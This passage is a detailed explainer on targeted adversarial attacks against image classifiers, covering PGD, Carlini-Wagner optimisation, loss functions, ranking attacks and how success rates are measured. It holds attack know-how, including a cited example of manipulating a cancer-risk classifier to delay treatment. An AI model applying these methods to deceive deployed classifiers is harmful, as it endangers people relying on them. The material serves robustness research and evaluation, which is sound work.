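# Adversarial perturbations that make image classifiers predict a chosen class

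## What does it mean to push a classifier toward a chosen class?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, computed to make a machine learning model get that input wrong. For an image classifier, the input is a picture and the mistake is a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label, called the target class, in advance. For example, an attacker might alter a picture of a cat with "owl" as the target class. A person still sees a cat, but the attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the picture "owl" rather than another wrong label such as "fox".

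Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied them to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year. Szegedy and colleagues' method already targeted chosen classes, searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier report a given label. It made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich", with an average change of 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They suspected that such images lie in rare pockets that ordinary test sets almost never hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in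 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the images fill broad regions, and that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear formulas. They also introduced a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method, that was fast enough to run during training.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Colour images carry three numbers per pixel, so the 299-by-299 pictures that go into Inception v3, a network much used in this research, come to 268,203. The network passes the list through its layers and produces one raw score for each class, the logit. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, that means 1,000 logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

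p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(m))]

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the order of the scores. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a cat logits of 10 for cat, 9 for fox and 8.5 for owl, the probabilities are about 63%, 23% and 14%, and the label is "cat". An attacker who wants the label "owl" has to make owl's logit higher than the other two, by any margin.

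An attacker decides which pixels to change by using the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. This gradient is a list as long as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value increases. If the score is the owl logit, a positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the logit, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training, produces this list with little computation. Training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack adjusts the pixels while the weights stay fixed.

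### Targets, budgets and access

An attack changes an original image x, whose true class is y, into a new image x′. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier labels x′ as the target class t, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any label other than y. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) covers both in one formula by listing the acceptable labels. On ImageNet, the list has one label for a targeted attack and 999 for an untargeted one. Classifiers learn by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the output fits a given label badly. A targeted attack lowers the loss for t, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for y.

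Neither definition means much without a limit on the change, since anyone can get the label "owl" by pasting in a photograph of an owl. The limit is the budget, usually written ε (epsilon). Three ways of measuring a change dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an attack for each. They give very different readings of the same pattern:

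| Norm | What it measures | 10,000 pixels, each moved by 0.01 | One pixel moved from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel value | 0.01 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the summed squared changes | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 10,000 | 1 |

The two patterns have the same Euclidean length, although one is a faint haze and the other a white dot. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly, and they don't judge which is best.

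Budgets also need a stated scale. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16/255 in the L∞ norm, a common budget for attacks meant to carry over between models. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known picture, the ε of 0.007 is one step, though it would be nearly two on the 0-to-1 scale, because the network converts pixels to a different range first.

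The remaining condition is what the attacker can see. White-box access means the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which in practice requires knowing its architecture and weights. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. Researchers study this case to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. An attacker who sees the scores can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change (a score-based attack). An attacker who sees only the final label has to search for where the label changes (a decision-based attack). An attacker who cannot query the model can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the victim model. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture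 but not the weights.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is odd, on the face of it, that a change of one per cent per pixel should matter at all. The simplest possible classifier shows why it can. Let each logit be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gap between owl's logit and cat's is then a weighted sum as well:

gap(x) = Σ [w_owl(i) − w_cat(i)] · x(i) + constant

In the example above the gap stands at −1.5, which is cat's lead. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the two sets of weights differ by 0.02 at every pixel, with owl's weight the larger at some pixels and cat's at others. The attacker may move each pixel by 0.01. Brightening a pixel where owl has the larger weight, or darkening one where cat has, moves the gap by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. That is next to nothing, but it happens 10,000 times and always in owl's favour, so the gap moves by 2. Cat's lead of 1.5 turns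 into a deficit of 0.5. (The sum assumes that no pixel is already so close to black or white that it has no room to move.)

Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula for this. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and no pixel may change by more than ε, the most effective pattern shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

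The gap shifts by 2 because the signs agree. If the attacker still changed every pixel by 0.01 but chose up or down by coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel, and the gap would typically shift by only 0.02. Szegedy and colleagues measured the same contrast on handwritten digits. For a small network with two hidden layers, computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on 5%. They also fooled classifiers with no hidden layers using changes of a similar size, which fits the linear account well.

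Deep networks are not linear, and how well the linear explanation applies to them is disputed. A single step computed as if the network were linear often works, which supports the explanation. At a budget of 0.25 on digit images, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method gave a shallow linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network 89.4%. But many modern networks consist of a great number of linear pieces joined at their edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than lines in random directions tend to. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image. Carlini and Wagner, however, tracked the target's logit along such lines for 1,000 images from each of two datasets and found that it rose almost in proportion to the distance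 travelled (a correlation above 0.9). The two findings are probably compatible, since many short pieces with roughly similar slopes add up to a nearly straight climb. The arithmetic of the linear example explains fairly well why small pushes accumulate, but it is a poor guide to how far any particular network's output will move.

### Why a chosen class costs more

To become the predicted label, owl must outscore fox as well as cat. Suppose fox's weights also differ from cat's by 0.02 at every pixel, and the difference has the same sign as owl's at nine pixels in ten. The pattern computed for owl then also raises fox by 1.6 relative to cat. Fox goes from 1.0 behind cat to 0.6 ahead, while owl ends only 0.5 ahead, so the label becomes "fox". This succeeds as an untargeted attack because the label is wrong, but it fails as a targeted attack because the label isn't "owl". Owl overtakes fox only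 when the change per pixel exceeds 0.0125. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could have aimed at fox from the start, which takes a change of just over 0.005 per pixel.

For every classifier, the smallest change that causes some error is the smallest of the changes that reach each wrong class. No target class can therefore require a smaller change than that, and most will require a larger one. *Opportunistic Target Selection* describes this difference in terms of computation.

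As that 2026 paper points out, the usual untargeted loss lowers the true class's score without specifying which class gains, and a common variant pushes toward whichever other class is currently nearest. A targeted attack must reach one particular class, and the regions of other classes can lie between that class and the original. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates this for low-ranking targets. Finding the target region is itself difficult for an attacker who sees only labels. According to *GuidedRay* (2026), many such attacks therefore start from a real image of the target class and work back toward the original image.

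Some classes are harder to reach than others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step toward each of ten classes in turn. The step always worked for frogs and trucks but worked only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They expected success to fall as the number of classes grows, because a step toward one class is then more likely to also raise another class's score.

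Carlini and Wagner measured how much more a targeted attack has to change an image to fool Inception v3, which has 1,000 classes. The average Euclidean length of the change was 0.32 for any wrong class, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. The gap was far wider in the number of altered pixels (48, 410 and 5,200) and much narrower in the largest change per pixel (0.004, 0.006 and 0.01). How much harder a targeted attack is therefore depends a good deal on the norm. Targeted attacks also get more update steps in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which allows them 300 and untargeted attacks 10.

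The newest measurements come from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The researchers shrank the same images to four resolutions, from 64 by 64 up to 400 by 400, trained separate classifiers at each, and attacked the most robust classifier for each dataset and size. To succeed on 90% of images, targeted attacks needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, and up to 6.5 times for the hardest target class. Squaring exaggerates the difference; in Euclidean length the average factor is about 1.5 to 2. That is below Carlini and Wagner's factor of three, but these classifiers had 10 to 30 classes instead of 1,000, and the two studies differ in many other ways. Both kinds of attack became easier as resolution rose. The ratio between them mostly shrank too, for example from 3.6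 to 2.6 on food photographs, but it ended slightly higher on a set of AI-generated images, which the researchers attribute to numerical noise in very small values.

They also offer a theorem on why the overhead should stay small. If every class occupies at least a fraction V of the space of possible images, reaching a particular class takes at most an extra Euclidean length of about √(ln(1/V)/π), whatever the number of pixels. For V = 1/1,000 that is roughly 1.5, which is very little per value when spread over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The theorem also assumes that the images of each class spread fairly evenly through that space, but the same study finds that real image classes are concentrated in tiny parts of it, and more so as resolution rises. The measured trend still holds, but the theorem does not explain it because its guarantee does not apply to real photographs.

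### The forms a perturbation can take

Faint noise fitted to one image is the classic form of perturbation and the easiest to analyse. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), also covers changes to a single pixel, slight spatial distortions, printed images and 3D-printed objects. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that an attacker adds to many different images. A patch is an opaque pattern that replaces a limited region, and in the physical world it may be a sticker on a road sign. An overlay is partly transparent and covers some or all of the picture. An attacker can also make a composite attack by applying several kinds of perturbation to the same image in sequence. The budget has to suit the form. A limit of 16/255 per pixel makes sense for noise, but a patch may change its pixels completely, so the budget needs to limit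 its area instead.

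## How is a targeted perturbation computed for one image?

Attackers state the problem in two ways. One version fixes the budget ε and asks for the change δ that makes the loss for the target class t as small as possible:

minimise loss(x + δ, t), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x(i) + δ(i) ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

The other version fixes the label and asks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise size(δ), with label(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x(i) + δ(i) ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

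The attacker changes the image in small steps, recomputing the gradient at each step, because deep networks are too irregular for a formula to give the perturbation directly. When the perturbation's size has a fixed limit, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The best-known method for finding the smallest perturbation is Carlini and Wagner's.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method with smaller steps. A targeted run goes as follows:

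1. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. The network processes the current image, and the attacker computes a loss that falls as the target class gains ground.
3. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of the loss. Each pixel value moves by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss, however large or small its gradient entry is.
4. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the allowed range (the projection).
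5. Any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 until the classifier reports the target class or the allotted number of steps runs out. In symbols, one round is:

x(k+1) = clip( project( x(k) − α · sign(∇loss(x(k), t)) ) )

An untargeted attacker replaces t with the true class y and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

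With a budget of 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and is brightened at every step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. A pixel that starts at 250 would reach 256 at the third step, but clipping reduces it to 255. Another pixel may brighten for three steps and then darken because the gradient changed sign as the rest of the image changed, a correction that a single large step cannot make.

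The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, because the best small step then moves every pixel as far as allowed. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attacker scales the whole gradient to a fixed length and shrinks the total change back to the limit if it becomes too long.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. The researchers ran it untargeted from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The argument has held up fairly well for their own network, which was trained on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its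 robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack, was 47% for a budget of 8/255. A much more varied set of attacks, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), lowered it only to 44%. In the same tests, the robust accuracy of other networks fell by 30 points or more, often because the original attack had used an unsuitable loss.

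### The smallest sufficient change

A PGD attacker has to pick a budget beforehand. Carlini and Wagner's method finds out how much change a given image needs. The obstacle is the condition label(x + δ) = t, which is either true or false and so has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function that reaches zero exactly when the target catches up with its strongest rival:

f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − target's logit, −κ )

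They then minimise a sum, here in its Euclidean form:

(length of δ)² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much extra change the attacker will accept for a gain in the target's score. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range. In their comparison of loss functions, they used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. In 70% of cases the result was within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%.

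The number κ is how far the attacker wants the target class's score to exceed the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two scores are equal. From then on, only the length term has any effect, and it pulls the image back toward the original, so the search settles close to the boundary between the two classes. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change to the image.

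The method also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping. The attacker writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any number w, and adjusts w. Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the next step then starts from a different image than the one they computed.

The other two norms need indirect methods. If the attacker penalises the largest change directly, the gradient affects only the most changed pixel, and the search alternates between two pixels as each in turn becomes the most changed. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes are below it. To alter as few pixels as possible, they run the Euclidean attack, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the attack fails.

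When repeated signed steps were run on Inception v3 with the smallest budget that worked, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.01 for a random target class and 0.03 for the least likely one. These changes were about 1.7 and 3 times as large as those Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, but that attack took roughly ten times as long. Signed steps are good enough for most tests at a fixed budget, but claims about how little change an image needs should be based on the slower attack.

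### Three losses

Both methods can be used with different losses. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p(t), which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. The margin loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The logit loss is the negative of the target's logit, and *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argued for using it in targeted attacks.

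Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 4 and 3 for the two rivals and 1 for the target. The probabilities are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Later in the attack, the rivals' logits have fallen to 2 and 1, and the target's has risen to 10. The table lists the gradient of each loss with respect to the logits, in the order first rival, second rival, target. The attack moves against the gradient, so it raises any logit with a negative entry.

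| | Early: logits 4, 3 and 1 (target) | Late: logits 2, 1 and 10 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.9995 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | 0.705, 0.260, −0.965 | 0.0003, 0.0001, −0.0005 |
| Margin gradient | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Logit-loss gradient | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |

(With Carlini and Wagner's floor at κ = 0, the late margin gradient is zero, since the target already leads.)

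Zhao and colleagues show that, under cross-entropy, the target logit's entry in the gradient is −1 + p(t), so it shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Logit Margin Matters* that this starts when the target logit leads by about 6, and that the lead then stops growing. To fix this, they divide all logits by a constant before applying softmax. In the late column, dividing by 5 raises the size of the target's gradient from 0.0005 to about 0.05. An attacker who only wants the target label already has it by then, but the extra lead matters if the attack has to transfer to another model.

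The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because a signed step ignores the gradient's size. A gradient of 0.0005 moves a pixel exactly as far as a gradient of 1. If there were only one rival class, cross-entropy and the margin loss would give identical signed steps, at least in exact arithmetic. With several rivals, the steps can differ because cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers every rival's in proportion to its probability, while the margin loss lowers only the strongest rival's. The logit loss ignores the rivals. This has a drawback, since Weng and colleagues found that long runs with the logit loss also raised the logits of other classes considerably.

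The size of the loss's gradient matters when the loss is added to a length term, as in Carlini and Wagner's method. They compared seven losses on handwritten digits. For random targets, cross-entropy and the margin loss both always succeeded, with average Euclidean lengths of 4.35 and 3.47. A loss that only penalized target probabilities below one half succeeded on 55% of images. The target probability is close to zero and nearly flat around the original image, so the loss's weight, c, had to average a million for the search to leave that region. Once the probability began to rise, the same c made the steps far too greedy.

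The best loss for PGD depends on the network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 comparison of PGD losses, found the margin loss the most reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy in some cases. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during a run lowered robust accuracy by about one further percentage point. The comparison used untargeted attacks, but relying on a single loss is probably unsafe for targeted attacks too.

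### Why untargeted tests use targets

Someone testing a defence usually wants to know whether any wrong label is reachable, and aiming at each wrong class in turn often finds more errors than an untargeted attack. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains this with an image that consists of a single number. Within the perturbation budget, moving the number left reaches class 2, while moving it right brings class 1 closer but never close enough. An untargeted margin loss moves the number toward whichever wrong class is nearer, so a run that starts on the right moves toward class 1 and gets stuck at the edge of the budget. Half of all random starts fail in this way, so two untargeted runs succeed 75% of the time, whereas two targeted runs, one aimed at each wrong class, always succeed.

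The same thing happened with a million random three-class linear classifiers. Two untargeted tries found an existing error 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when the perturbation could reach only one wrong class. Perturbations can reach fewer wrong classes on better classifiers, so untargeted attacks are weakest against the classifiers that most need a careful test. Gowal and colleagues prove that trying every class always finds the best attack on a linear classifier. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the untargeted attack does better.

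AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of tests, builds on this idea. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them produces a wrong label. Two are targeted, and each tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the other, FAB, searches for the smallest change. FAB's untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted form uses only the boundary between the true class and one target. The remaining two attacks, PGD with cross-entropy and a random search that uses only the model's scores, are untargeted.

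The targeted PGD uses a margin between the true class y and the target, divided by the spread of the top logits:

loss = −(z(y) − z(t)) / (z(1st) − ½[z(3rd) + z(4th)])

Here z(1st), z(3rd) and z(4th) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The attacker increases this loss instead of lowering it. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack just by producing very large logits.

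Croce and Hein compared this attack with its untargeted counterpart on 36 defended photograph classifiers, and the targeted version left lower robust accuracy on 35. On an ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one. The largest difference on CIFAR-10 was 12.5 points. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was slightly better on six of nine networks. Gowal and colleagues saw the same reversal on digits, where a well-tuned ordinary PGD left 88.21% robust accuracy and the attack that tried every class left 88.36%. These figures don't measure how often an attack produced the chosen class, because any wrong label counts as a success.

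### Dictating a whole ranking

In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses the K highest-ranked classes and their order. With K = 3, an attacker might want the classifier to rank owl first, teapot second and bus third for a picture of a cat. The logit for owl must then exceed the logit for teapot, which must exceed the logit for bus, which must exceed all the others. With K = 1, this is the ordinary targeted attack.

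*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a medical tool that sorts scans into seven levels of cancer risk, and an attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment. Forcing the top label to "low" looks suspicious if "very high" comes second, but a top three of "moderate, low, minimal" looks like an ordinary result.

Earlier attacks that tried to choose the order of the top K classes mostly failed beyond K = 10. QuadAttacK reached K = 20 by working on the features that enter the network's last layer, where the logits are simple weighted sums. It finds the smallest change to the features that gives the chosen ranking, then uses backpropagation to turn it into a change to the pixels, which is not necessarily small.

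Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, therefore work on the pixels directly, with a method called RisingAttacK. It starts from the Jacobian, a table with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that pixel value. For their ImageNet networks, the table has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. They reduce the rows to the K targets, a selection of other logits (for example, five times K) and one added term. They then combine neighbouring rows so that each new row describes a gap that must be positive for the ranking to be right. With five targets and 25 other logits, there are 30 gaps.

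Singular value decomposition breaks this smaller table into 30 mutually perpendicular patterns over the pixels, called the right singular vectors. Each has a singular value, which measures how much the gaps change when the image moves a fixed distance along that pattern. As long as the network behaves linearly, any part of the perturbation perpendicular to all 30 patterns adds length without changing any gap. The smallest perturbation must therefore be a weighted sum of the 30 patterns, so the attacker has to find 30 weights instead of 150,528 pixel changes.

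The network isn't linear, so RisingAttacK recomputes the table and solves for new weights 30 or 60 times. After each solution, it trims the largest 0.5% of pixel changes. It normally looks for the mixture that stays closest to the original image, but if too many rounds pass without the right ranking, it looks for the smallest change to the current image.

One step in the published derivation does not hold in general, because it multiplies both sides of a set of inequalities by a rotation matrix, which preserves equations but not inequalities. The argument that the best perturbation is a mixture of the patterns doesn't depend on that step, and the reported success rates come from the networks' actual outputs.

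The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, which all four tested networks classified correctly. For each K, every image got five random target lists. The table gives results at 60 steps for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer. The figures for largest change are averages over successful attacks only.

| Network and K | QuadAttacK: success | RisingAttacK: success | QuadAttacK: largest change | RisingAttacK: largest change |
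|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-50, 20 | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50, 30 | 20.8% | 66.4% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| ViT-B, 1 | 99.98% | 93.9% | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| ViT-B, 5 | 99.8% | 57.1% | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| ViT-B, 30 | 32.7% | 95.3% | 0.103 | 0.088 |

RisingAttacK clearly lets an attacker impose longer rankings, and at K = 20 on ResNet-50 its largest change is about a quarter as big. For a single target, its perturbations are smaller but it doesn't succeed more often. The result for five targets on ViT-B is odd, because the same attack succeeded on 99.4% of images with ten targets, which should be harder.

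Paniagua and colleagues nevertheless describe RisingAttacK as better in every setting, based on a combined score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. They count any score above 1 as a win. The five-target case on ViT-B scores 1.76, although the attack failed on more than 40% of the images. RisingAttacK is also slow for long rankings. With 30 targets on ViT-B, it took 43 seconds per image, while QuadAttacK took 5.

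### How an attack fails

The simplest reason a targeted attack fails is that it takes too few steps. Carlini and Wagner tested the one-step method on Inception v3, using the best step size for each image. It reached a random target on only 2% of images and the least likely target on none, while taking many small steps reached them on 99% and 98%. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, each step is a tenth of the budget, so a pixel needs at least ten steps to reach its limit. The benchmark allows targeted attacks 300 steps, most of which rearrange the pattern within the budget.

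More steps don't help if the step size is wrong. Gowal and colleagues found that the common default, cross-entropy loss with a constant step of about a tenth of the perturbation budget, was suboptimal on every dataset and network they tried. Croce and Hein's version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps improved the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks.

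A vanishing gradient is more harmful, since it may prevent the attack from starting. Single-precision arithmetic can't distinguish a probability from 1 once the gap is below about 0.00000003, which corresponds to a logit lead of roughly 17 over one rival class. The computed value of −1 + p is then exactly zero, and the small probabilities of the other classes can also round to zero. A signed step doesn't help, because the sign of zero is zero.

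An untargeted cross-entropy attack has this problem at the start, when the network is confident in the true class. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, such an attack lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the targeted part of AutoAttack lowered it to 41.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy became effective too.

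In a targeted cross-entropy attack, the gradient should be strongest at the start, when the target's probability is near zero, but rounding can also interfere there. Carlini and Wagner examined networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that made the logits about 80 times larger. The target's probability was often rounded to exactly zero, which made the gradient of a loss computed from it zero too. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) treats successful and unsuccessful targeted attacks as separate cases of this problem and derives a scaling factor for the logits that keeps the numerical error small.

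Failures are harder to interpret when the target is distant, because a failed run doesn't show whether the target region lies entirely outside the budget or the search missed a perturbation that reaches it. Signed steps need larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, so at some budgets they will fail on images that a better search could still push to the target. Restarting from several random points reduces this risk. A class's rank on the original image is only a rough guide to its distance, since Paniagua and colleagues found that lists of the lowest-ranked classes were no harder to impose than random lists.

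Finally, an attack can fail when the image is saved, because the optimiser works with fractions of a level and saving rounds them to whole levels. A pixel value changed from 100 to 100.4 is saved as 100, and one changed to 100.6 is saved as 101. This rarely matters at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but it matters a great deal for Carlini and Wagner's attacks, whose changes can be as small as one level. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest level and, if the classifier no longer predicts the target class, change one pixel value at a time until it does. This worked in every case they tried.

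Carlini and Wagner noted that earlier work had largely ignored this rounding problem, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) later examined its effects across 35 attack methods and 20 software tools. That study proposes searching over whole levels from the start. Choosing the rounding well takes less computation. *DMS* (2024) rounds each value up or down according to the gradient, so that rounding helps the attack instead of weakening it at random. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats choosing the pixels' levels as a separate optimisation problem, since even two options for each of n pixel values give 2ⁿ possible images. PGD avoids the problem if it starts from the original image and both the step and the budget are whole numbers of levels, because every value it produces is then a whole level.

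## How is the success of a targeted attack measured?

The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The error rate under attack is the share that it assigns to any wrong class. The error rate can be much higher, since an attack that aims for "owl" may instead make the classifier label many cat images "fox".

Papers use the same names for different measures. *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers attacks on radar images, treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for one untargeted measure. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses "fooling rate" for the share of images that reach a chosen target. A fooling rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. The formulas also differ in which images they count.

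### Which images count

Suppose an attacker tries to make a classifier label 1,000 images "owl", and none of them shows an owl. Before the attack, the classifier labels 800 correctly and 200 wrongly, including 40 that it labels "owl". After the attack, it labels 900 wrongly, including the same 200. It labels 640 of those 900 "owl", including the same 40.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw targeted success rate | 640 of 1,000 | 64.0% |
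| Targeted success rate on eligible images | 600 of 960 | 62.5% |
| Error rate under attack | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Error rate on images labelled correctly before the attack | 700 of 800 | 87.5% |

The raw success rate includes, as successes, 40 images that the classifier already assigned to the target class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore exclude such images. They also exclude images that actually show the target class. If the classifier had mistaken an owl for a cat, an attack that made it predict "owl" would have corrected an error.

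The correction is small here because the attack is strong. If a share b of the images starts and stays in the target class, and the attack succeeds on a share s of the rest, then:

raw rate = b + (1 − b) · s

If b is 4% and s is 62.5%, the raw rate is 64%. If b stays at 4% but s is 5%, the raw rate is 8.8%, nearly twice s. The correction therefore matters most for weak attacks, such as many of those on models the attacker can't inspect.

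Carlini and Wagner used a stricter rule on ImageNet and attacked only images that the classifier labelled correctly. They point out that otherwise, with a classifier that is 80% accurate, an attacker who accepts any wrong label would succeed on 20% of images without changing them. In the example, their rule keeps 800 images and drops a cat that the classifier already labels "fox", while the rule of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues keeps that cat. The broader rule is better for measuring how often an attacker can get "owl", and the stricter one for measuring how often an attack spoils a correct prediction.

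Untargeted success rates have the same problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that divides by all images and would give 90% in the example, whereas the formula in *SAIPAS* would give 87.5%. Readers can convert one rate into the other if they know the accuracy before the attack. Robust accuracy is that accuracy times the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack, here 80% × 12.5% = 10%.

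### Top-five success and confidence

Some studies count an attack as successful if the target is among the five classes with the highest scores. This is a much weaker test, because the classifier may still predict the correct class. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) required the target to rank first on the model they used to compute their images, but accepted the top five on other models because the target rarely ranked first there with any method. Their attack ranked the target first for 97.82% of images on the original model, but put it in the top five for at most 11.54% on any other model. A random ranking of 1,000 classes would put the target in the top five 0.5% of the time, so the rates below 1% in the same comparison are hardly better than chance.

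Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class after the attack. It is a useful addition to the success rate but a poor substitute for it. Suppose one attack gives the target class 45% on every image, and the next most likely class always gets 40%. This attack succeeds every time. Another attack gives the target class 98% on half the images and 2% on the other half, so it has a higher average confidence, 50%, but succeeds only half the time. Low confidence also doesn't always mean the attack is weak, since Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 is designed to stop close to the decision boundary.

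### When the target is already in the picture

Eligibility matters a great deal when the attacker adds something that looks like the target. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of a subject, such as a particular dog, with a second object in the background. This object, called a carrier, is meant to take up some of the adversarial changes that would otherwise spoil the subject. If the target is "ambulance", the carrier can be an actual ambulance (a target carrier) or something else, such as a minivan (a non-target carrier). With a target carrier, the classifier may predict "ambulance" before any attack begins.

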